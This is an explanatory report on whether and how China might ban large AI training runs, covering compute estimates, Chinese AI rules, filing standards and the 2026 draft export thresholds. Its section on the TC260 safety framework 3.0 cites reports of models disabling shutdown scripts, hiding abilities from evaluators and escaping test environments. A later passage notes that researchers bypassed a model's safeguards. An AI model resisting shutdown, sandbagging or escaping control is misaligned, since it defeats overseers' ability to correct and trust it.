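# Chinese government bans on large AI training runs: current rules, possible forms, warning signs and prospects to 2040

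## What would count as a Chinese ban on large training runs?

A Chinese ban on large training runs would be an order by the Chinese state that stops artificial intelligence (AI) developers from training models above a set size. Beijing could publish it as a law or regulation, or get the same result quietly by pressuring companies or delaying their applications. As of early December 2026, no published Chinese rule banned such training, and there was no good public evidence of a hidden one that did.

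China already controls much of what its AI companies do, and it has proposed further controls. Some of these superficially resemble a ban on large training runs, and a few could become one. A forecast of "a ban by 2030" is therefore of little use unless readers agree on what counts as a ban, including whether a licensing scheme would.

### How to measure a training run

The behaviour of a large language model depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training run is one continuous effort to produce a model by adjusting those parameters using data. The data is text split into tokens, each about the length of a short word. The computer predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

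The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, so a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100 trillion trillion operations. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, FLOP counts the calculations in a run, while FLOPS, operations per second, measures the speed of the machine. A slow cluster, meaning a set of AI chips linked to train one model together, can still complete a very large run given enough time.

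A rule of thumb gives the size of a run from two numbers that developers often publish:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, but it is accurate enough to place a run within the right power of ten.

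DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. That makes

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or roughly a thirtieth of 10^26. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the same model at 3 × 10^24.

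Chip-hours provide another check on the compute figure. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the main phase of training. Dividing the total training compute by that time implies about 340 trillion operations per second from each chip, which is a plausible result at around a third of the chip's rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The company's cluster of 2,048 chips finished the job in under two months, but at the same pace it would have needed about four and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Reaching that total in three months would have taken about 37,000 chips. Chips have become faster since 2024, so fewer would be needed now, but a run of that size is still an industrial undertaking, which is much of the reason compute appeals to regulators.

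The formula uses a model's active parameters, which are easy to confuse with its total parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too much. Headlines about very large Chinese models can mislead in the same way. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes developers building ever larger models despite American restrictions. But a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 30 trillion training tokens would need only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a ban at 10^26 would not cover it.

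The drafters of a size limit also have to decide what counts toward it. DeepSeek's published total of 2.788 million chip-hours covers the official run but not earlier research and test runs. Work on the model after the main phase took about 124,000 of those hours, less than 5%, but a developer can use far more. If a rule counted only the main phase, a company could end that phase just under the limit and continue training the model under another name.

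Even a careful count of training compute measures only an input to a model's capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that does more calculation each time someone uses it. A ban on training runs above a set size could therefore be fully obeyed and still fail to limit what Chinese models can do. Such a rule would still count as a ban, even if it worked poorly.

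### Who could give the order

Several bodies in Beijing could plausibly stop a training run. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) passes most national laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below it, issues administrative regulations and can instruct the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services offered to the public. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, sometimes jointly with another body. It issued its latest draft list of controlled technologies with the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

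Two other bodies influence the physical infrastructure for training. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, has a say in approving data centres and their energy use. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecommunications and much of the hardware industry, and helps write technical standards. Either could make a large run impossible at a given site without mentioning AI models.

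The Communist Party's central commissions, including those for cyberspace, science and technology, and national security, rank above the ministries. They set the policy that state bodies carry out, and they publish little of what they decide. Party and state also overlap here, since the CAC doubles as the office of the cyberspace commission and the science ministry does the same for the science and technology commission. A decision to limit training would quite likely start at the commission level, whichever body later issued it.

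The form of an order matters as well as who issues it. Laws rank highest, then the State Council's administrative regulations, then the rules that individual ministries issue. Ministries also put out notices and opinions, which have less formal standing but which companies seldom ignore. Mandatory technical standards are legally binding, while recommended ones carry weight mainly when a regulator relies on them. Officials can also act informally through window guidance, which means instructing companies, usually by word of mouth and without publishing anything.

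China's Legislation Law bars ministries from issuing rules that reduce rights or add duties without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. An outright ban issued by one ministry alone would therefore have a weaker legal basis than one passed by the NPC Standing Committee. That would probably give companies little protection, since few would want to challenge their own regulator.

### A test for a ban

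An official ban is a published Chinese rule that stops developers from carrying out training runs above a stated size. An unofficial ban has the same effect through unpublished instruction, withheld approval or pressure. Five questions help to tell either of them from lesser controls:

1. Who orders it?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. What size of run does it cover?
4. Does it stop the training itself?
5. Do the exceptions swallow it?

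To count as a ban, an order must come from the central Chinese state or the Party. A city turning down one data centre does not count, nor does a company deciding that a bigger model is not worth the money. The order must also bind the developers who could otherwise carry out such runs. A rule for universities alone would miss nearly all of them, and a rule for data centres on Chinese soil would not cover the computing centres that Chinese companies use abroad.

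The size threshold of an official ban is easy to identify because the text has to state it. A published prohibition on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would count from the day it took effect, even if no Chinese developer could reach that size for years, though it would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than of the state of China's industry. An unofficial ban may have no published threshold, so outsiders would have to infer one from which runs went ahead and which did not.

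Most hard cases involve exceptions. If Beijing required a licence for every training run above 10^26 FLOP, the scheme would count as a ban if the regulator generally refused applications, whatever the scheme was called, but as supervision if it routinely granted them. Counting refusals would not be quite enough to tell the two apart, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply, so the classification should depend on whether runs of that size still happen.

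A ban with exemptions is harder to judge. Beijing might forbid large runs in general but allow them at two or three approved companies or state laboratories. If those are the developers that would have done the largest runs anyway, the exemption defeats the ban, and the policy is closer to an industrial policy. If the only exempt party is a small military programme and the commercial developers have all had to stop, it seems right to call the policy a ban. Reasonable people will disagree about cases in between.

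### Four things that resemble a ban

Registration, or beian, is the control Chinese AI companies know best. A company files a service or an algorithm with a regulator. In practice this can work as an approval, because officials can leave an application unanswered. But the requirement applies to services for the public, so a developer can train a model of any size and keep it in-house while it waits. Registration would become a ban only if regulators required it before training began and then withheld it from large runs.

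Limits on release apply even later in a model's life. Beijing could forbid companies to publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or could keep the most capable systems off the market altogether. Either step would make large runs less profitable, and some developers might scale back. But companies could still choose to train, and one with patient investors or a government customer could continue as before. Release limits therefore fail the fourth question, although their commercial effect could be large.

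Export limits have caused the most recent confusion. In October 2026 MOFCOM proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, but these concern transfer abroad and would not stop a company in Hangzhou from training as large a model as it can at home. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, adds that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. It also reports that in July Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI possible restrictions on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. An unofficial ban on large training runs would concern the same companies and roughly the same models, but the talks were about overseas access, and it would be a stretch to read them as a step towards limiting training.

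A shortage of chips can limit the size of training runs more effectively than many rules. Washington restricts the sale to China of the advanced chips that frontier training needs, and AsiaOne credits those controls with helping to keep American companies ahead, even as Chinese rivals find ways around them. The controls don't count as a Chinese ban because a foreign government imposes them. If Beijing itself rationed chips, the answer would depend on how it did so. Denying chips or electricity to every project above a certain size would be an unofficial ban, whatever officials called it, but steering scarce chips towards favoured projects would not, because those projects could still train large models.

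### Compute thresholds in other countries

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The thresholds that Western governments have adopted all impose duties rather than prohibitions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that informed the state's legislation, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which those who pass a given value face more scrutiny than those who do not.

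| Instrument | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reporting, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reporting; safety frameworks for large companies | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

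The European Union comes closest to regulating the run itself. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training has finished. The provider may then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. If it fails, it may continue but must evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

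Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Keeping a model off the European market is a serious penalty, but it limits release rather than training. The Act's outright prohibitions cover certain practices, not models above a certain size. In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the figure updated. If the threshold were a ban, the dispute would have been about whether developers could build those models at all.

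California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to the text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York and Illinois have based their laws on similar duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

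The American executive order of October 2023 was lighter, requiring developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies that rented out computing power also had to report if they hosted clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough connections between the machines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

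No country appears to have since enacted a ban on training by size, though legislators have tried to go further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would outlaw "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The pause would stop development itself, which neither the European nor the Californian law does. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines the forbidden systems by what they can do, such as matching human performance across a broad range of tasks, and gives no figure for compute. If Beijing adopted the same wording, nobody could tell which runs had to stop until a regulator set a compute threshold, and only then would it be an official ban.

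Bans based on the size of a training run are found in researchers' proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements and separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight give figures, and their strict thresholds for training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Because that range is thousandfold, two people who both favour "a ban on large training runs" may disagree widely about which runs to forbid. The draft treaty that puts DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP is at the low end. It would forbid new runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, a size that 16 Nvidia H100 chips can reach in about a week. By its own estimate, 50 to 100 existing models, including DeepSeek-V3, were already above the higher threshold in mid-2025.

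## What do Chinese rules already require of those who train large models?

China regulates AI mainly when a company launches a service to the public, because the CAC started out policing online content and its AI rules have kept that focus. Several of the duties also cover training data, and the rules on research ethics can apply before any training begins. Bird & Bird's *AI governance in China* describes a patchwork of laws, regulations, policies and standards, which vary considerably in scope.

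| Rule | In force since | Who comes under it | Reach into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Online services that rank or recommend content | Very little |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that generate or alter media, and their suppliers | Security of training data |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China | Legality and quality of training data |
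| Science ethics review measures | December 2023 | Research in sensitive fields | Approval before some projects start |
| GB/T 45654 (recommended standard) | November 2025 | Generative AI service providers | Data screening, safety tests during training |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | Mainly the state itself | No direct duty on developers |

### Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

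The 2022 provisions concern the software that ranks news feeds, search results and shopping suggestions. Operators whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Regulators read that phrase broadly enough to include most chatbots open to the public. A company has ten working days after launch to file, so this rule can hardly stop anyone from training a model.

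"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The 2023 provisions on deep synthesis require companies that offer such services, and those that supply the technology, to keep their training data secure and follow privacy law where the data contains personal information. Tools for editing faces and voices also need a security assessment.

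Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that Western observers were wrong to dismiss these rules and the chatbot rules that followed, because they would reshape how Chinese companies build AI as well as how they deploy it. That seems right about data and content, but neither set of provisions appears to contain anything that would make a company train a smaller model.

### The Interim Measures for generative AI

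The CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They are still the main binding rule for large language models.

Article 7 covers both pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from bulk data, and the later phases that refine it. A provider must use data and base models from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. If the data includes personal information, the provider needs consent or another legal ground. The provider must also take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A developer that ignored these rules might be unable to launch its model lawfully after paying to train it. The article therefore affects what goes into a training run long before a regulator sees the model, but it does not limit the run's size.

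Article 17 requires services able to shape public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Article 19 lets inspectors ask a provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data. The CAC could use the scale of the data and the model's active parameter count to estimate the training compute of most commercial runs, but no rule requires it to act on this information.

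The Measures also contain a large exemption. Under Article 2, they do not apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Officials added this clause after public consultation on the April 2023 draft. A Chinese company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and used it only to write its own software would not have to file with the CAC or undergo a security assessment under the Measures, however capable the model was. The same would be true if the company served only customers abroad, though export rules might then apply. Officials who wanted to limit training through the Measures would first have to remove this exemption or find a way around it.

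### How one model gets through filing

A company in Hangzhou that has finished training a chatbot and wants to launch it in China prepares an application form, a security self-assessment, the user agreement, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. It sends these to the provincial cyberspace office in Zhejiang and gives officials access to the model to question it. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again. The CAC then adds the service to its public list, and the company displays the filing number in its app. A company that builds on someone else's filed model can usually complete a lighter registration with the province instead.

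The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It lists 31 kinds of risk, including inciting subversion of the state, age discrimination, leaking trade secrets and giving unreliable medical information. The company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which it must update weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must contain none of these risks.

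Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, so a company cannot pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics. A February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, required models to refuse at least 95% of the first bank and at most 5% of the second.

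The Interim Measures set no deadline for this process, and companies have commonly waited several months. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed filing with the CAC, 238 of them that year, and the total reached 346 three months later. One developer may have several services, but these figures do not suggest that the CAC uses filing to hold the industry back.

A refusal would still hurt our Hangzhou company, which would have spent its money on training and could not open the chatbot to the Chinese public. Repeated refusals could deter others from training very large models, but the tests measure a model's output and do not get harder as the model gets bigger.

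### Standards for training data

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the "T" indicates, but it is hard to avoid in practice because, according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the largest developers helped write the tests for their own models.

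Under the standard, a provider must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider must not collect from it. After collection, the provider must sample again, discard any source that fails, and filter everything that remains. An assessor can then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96% of them must be clean. A second check uses keywords or software classifiers on at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

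The last check is one of the few duties in Chinese AI regulation that grow with the size of a run. For a model trained on as much data as DeepSeek-V3, 10% of the data would be about 1.5 trillion tokens. A small classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 2 × 10^8 operations per token, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the whole check. That is about a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and filtering the entire dataset with the same classifier would take about a thousandth. Human review and lost data are larger burdens, but screening is unlikely to determine how large a model a company trains.

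Other clauses concern training. Developers must treat the safety of the model's output as one of their main measures of quality during training, inspect the model regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger), and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users. They must also reassess the model after an important update. These clauses apply to "service providers", so they don't cover a laboratory that offers no service. A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data in more detail.

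It is uncertain how strictly companies follow all this. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, in a note to its English translation, doubts that the more stringent measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Ethics review can come before training

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the science ministry and nine other bodies issued in 2023, apply at an earlier stage of a project than any CAC rule. Institutions that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas, and a project that needs review cannot start until the committee approves it.

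For seven kinds of project the committee's approval is not enough, and a panel of outside experts must review the decision. Four belong to biology and medicine: creating new species with major effects on people or the environment, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genetic material of human reproductive cells or early embryos, and clinical trials of brain implants for neurological or psychiatric illness. The other three cover AI or come close to it:

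- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Read literally, the second of these AI categories could cover the development of almost any general-purpose chatbot. A developer would then need to pass an expert re-review before starting work, which is the closest thing to a training permit in current Chinese rules. But no re-review is needed where another regulator already controls the activity and makes ethics part of its approval or supervision, and a company that expects to file with the CAC can argue that this exemption applies. There is no widely known case of an ethics panel stopping a large training run.

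The categories also ignore size. A small model built to steer opinion on social media would need re-review, but an enormous one that predicts protein shapes probably would not. The industry ministry's August 2025 draft of AI-specific ethics measures kept the same three AI categories. New AI ethics review regulations have since followed, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. If Beijing wanted to require approval for large runs without creating a new system, it could fairly easily add a fourth category with a compute threshold.

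### The Cybersecurity Law and enforcement in 2026

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first provision on AI in a national law. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates its first paragraph and a commentary by Zou Xuegeng, a legal scholar in Beijing. The paragraph says that the state supports research on algorithms, "advances" the development of computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. Zou reads the article as treating AI neither as a danger to contain nor as a field exempt from regulation.

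The article gives regulators a statutory basis for supervising AI risks, which could help a ministry write stricter rules later, but by itself it imposes no duty on a company planning a training run. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for serious violations of the law to RMB 10 million (about $1.49 million), according to Mills (2026), *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. That is roughly a quarter of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of its official V3 run at rental prices. An order to suspend a popular service would hurt a large developer far more than the fine.

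Enforcement became more active in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. The best-documented case came in April, when the CAC directed local authorities to act against the video editor Jianying, the character-chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Mills reports that the apps had failed to label AI-generated content properly, and that the authorities issued warnings and ordered them to correct the problem. All three apps belong to ByteDance, which also trains some of China's largest models, but the reported violations concerned labelling rather than the size of its training runs.

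The new sectoral rules follow the same pattern. Measures in force since 15 July 2026 require providers of humanlike AI companions to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and they ban one use of AI outright, virtual intimate relationships for minors.

### What the safety framework adds

Concern about the models themselves is easiest to find in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which has no legal force. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that also proposed GB/T 45654, has published a new version of it every September since 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body.

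TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came closer to a compute threshold than any later version. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain level, which it did not specify, and requiring safeguards throughout their life cycle, including research and development. As DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out, this was a proposal for future regulation, and the framework otherwise sorted risks by type without grading them by severity. It listed loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as a future risk.

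Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It also made preventing loss of control one of its general principles.

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It had drafted the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from one of the CAC's technical centres, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The language on loss of control is much more urgent than before. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens by stating that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems.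 One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times, through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

TC260 grades risks by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. This principle does not point towards limits on training, since a very large model that never leaves the laboratory would score high on intelligence but close to zero on scale of use. The section on computing facilities lists stolen models, hijacked training jobs, wasted computing resources and foreign export controls that cut off China's chips, but does not mention the risk of too much computing power. The framework also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

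None of the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. DataGuidance's *Overview of AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* describes the first as neither a law nor a national standard. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 non-mandatory but a benchmark that regulators may follow. That is plausible, since the requirements in GB/T 45654 also began as a TC260 technical document and later became a national standard. But the ideas closest to adoption concern AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. AI Safety in China describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them as priorities for the next year or two, with limits on how autonomously an agent may act.

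Officials are also still building the tools to examine models. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun work on a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Without such tools, a regulator would find it difficult to base a limit on what models can do. Training compute would be easier to measure, which is one reason Beijing might eventually favour a compute threshold.

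No binding Chinese rule currently appears to regulate domestic AI development or release based on a model's size or training compute. A developer's duties depend on whether it serves the public, what its data contains, what its model outputs and, for ethics review, the project's purpose. The comprehensive AI law that Beijing has long planned could change that. A Chinese ministry proposed a compute figure in the draft of October 2026, but did so to control exports.

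## What does China's 2026 compute threshold restrict?

China first proposed a compute threshold in Announcement No. 48, the draft export controls that MOFCOM and the science ministry published on 16 October 2026. Chinese commentators nicknamed it the "China AI ban", which has confused foreign readers.

### The draft list

The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export unlisted ones freely once the contract is registered.

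The figures for AI are in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex entry by entry. In the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) tries to work out which products the annex would cover.

| Technology | Condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data", then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Large models | Trained on "important data", then offered as a service | Restricted |
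| Core technology of large models | At least 10^26 FLOP, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten place | Restricted |
| High-performance AI agents | Mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Other advanced agents | For example, coordinating at least 60 agents at once | Restricted |
| AI chip design | Manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below | Restricted |
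| Computing clusters | Technology for more than 10,000 accelerator cards | Restricted |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the third row, and it can meet one while falling far short of another. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. The run takes about 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the compute threshold, but the model meets the parameter test. To meet the compute test as well, the developer would need to train it on about 280 trillion tokens.

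Many large Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so the parameter test will probably catch more of them than the compute test. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the 2 trillion figure, not 10^26, in the line under its headline. The ministry has not named any models, but by 荣's count, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, falls short but ranks in the top ten.

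Under the annex, a model counts as top-ten if it ranks there on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A small but very good model could therefore need a licence in March but not in June, after competitors had overtaken it. The developer also cannot know the model's ranking before training, though it can calculate the compute and parameter count.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. "Important data" is the next category down. Neither test depends on the size of the model.

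The cluster entry covers the engineering behind very large training runs, such as fast links between chips and methods for keeping a job going when some chips fail. At the per-chip speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 chips would take about eleven months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the cluster and compute thresholds describe projects of roughly similar size. According to 荣, a company would need a licence to sell a complete computing centre of this class to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, or to transfer the source code of its management software. The entry would not require a licence to build such a centre in China.

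### What counts as an export

In a question-and-answer document published the same day, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM says the central question is whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose the Hangzhou company that filed its chatbot with the CAC now has a model above one of the thresholds and wants foreign customers.

A Chinese developer could sell foreign customers access to a model through an app, a website, subscription software or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Neither this nor putting a lightweight version on a user's own device would count as exporting the model's technology. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as the difference between letting people use a service and transferring the technology underneath it.

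The company would need a licence to install the full model on a foreign bank's servers. It could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud servers abroad instead, because the ministry considers that risk easier to control.

Publishing the model's weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says would in practice let companies export as soon as they file. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. 荣 expects this to cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private.

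The ministry's exclusion of API access mentions only restricted models, not prohibited ones. A company that had trained a model on core data therefore cannot safely assume it could serve foreign customers, even through a website.

### The duty already in force

The licence thresholds are still only a proposal, and the public had until 15 November to comment on them. But the announcement also created a temporary registration requirement, which took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register beforehand on a MOFCOM website, and the requirement also covers exports already under way.

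The announcement lists four situations that require registration:

- transferring ownership of a technology abroad;
- licensing technology held in China for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands;
- any other case that MOFCOM specifies by notice or similar means.

The company gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement's main items do not include training compute. However, exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, and a developer with a model near 10^26 FLOP can hardly do that without counting the operations used to train it.

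DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first companies known to have registered. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the registrations on 22 October. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evidence for DeepSeek is thinner because it did not immediately respond to Reuters. Models DeepSeek had already published should be exempt, which suggests that it registered something new or was being cautious.

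English-language coverage made the step sound more like a permit than it was. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post as saying that the companies had "obtained" rights to release and license their models. The Chinese text says that they completed the registration formalities, the open-source release and the overseas licensing, and does not mention the state granting a right. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence. MOFCOM did, however, handle two leading developers within six days, which is some evidence that it did not mean to use the procedure to hold up releases.

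By early December MOFCOM does not appear to have published a final catalogue, and past revisions suggest it may take months. A draft from the end of 2022 became final on 21 December 2023, and the next, from January 2025, took about six months. At a similar pace, the new catalogue would arrive between spring and autumn 2027, and companies would have to keep registering until then. The thresholds may also change, since *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) found that the ministries had narrowed or clarified some of the 2022 draft's new entries on frontier technology after hearing from industry.

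### Where the draft came from

荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators began an investigation within two weeks, the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Beijing learned from the case that a company could take valuable AI technology out of China by moving and then finding a buyer. The registration duty now explicitly covers changes of control.

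The United States set another precedent on 12 June 2026, when its Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The order thus showed that a government could treat mere access to a model as an export. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), it came days after the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and followed a report from Amazon that researchers had got round Mythos 5's safeguards. The order cut off foreign users only briefly, and by the end of June the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners.

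It is unclear how much the American order influenced Beijing. Yuyuan Tantian dates the first work on the draft to the first half of 2026, which could be before or after 12 June. The timing fits the Manus case better, though the order may well have added urgency.

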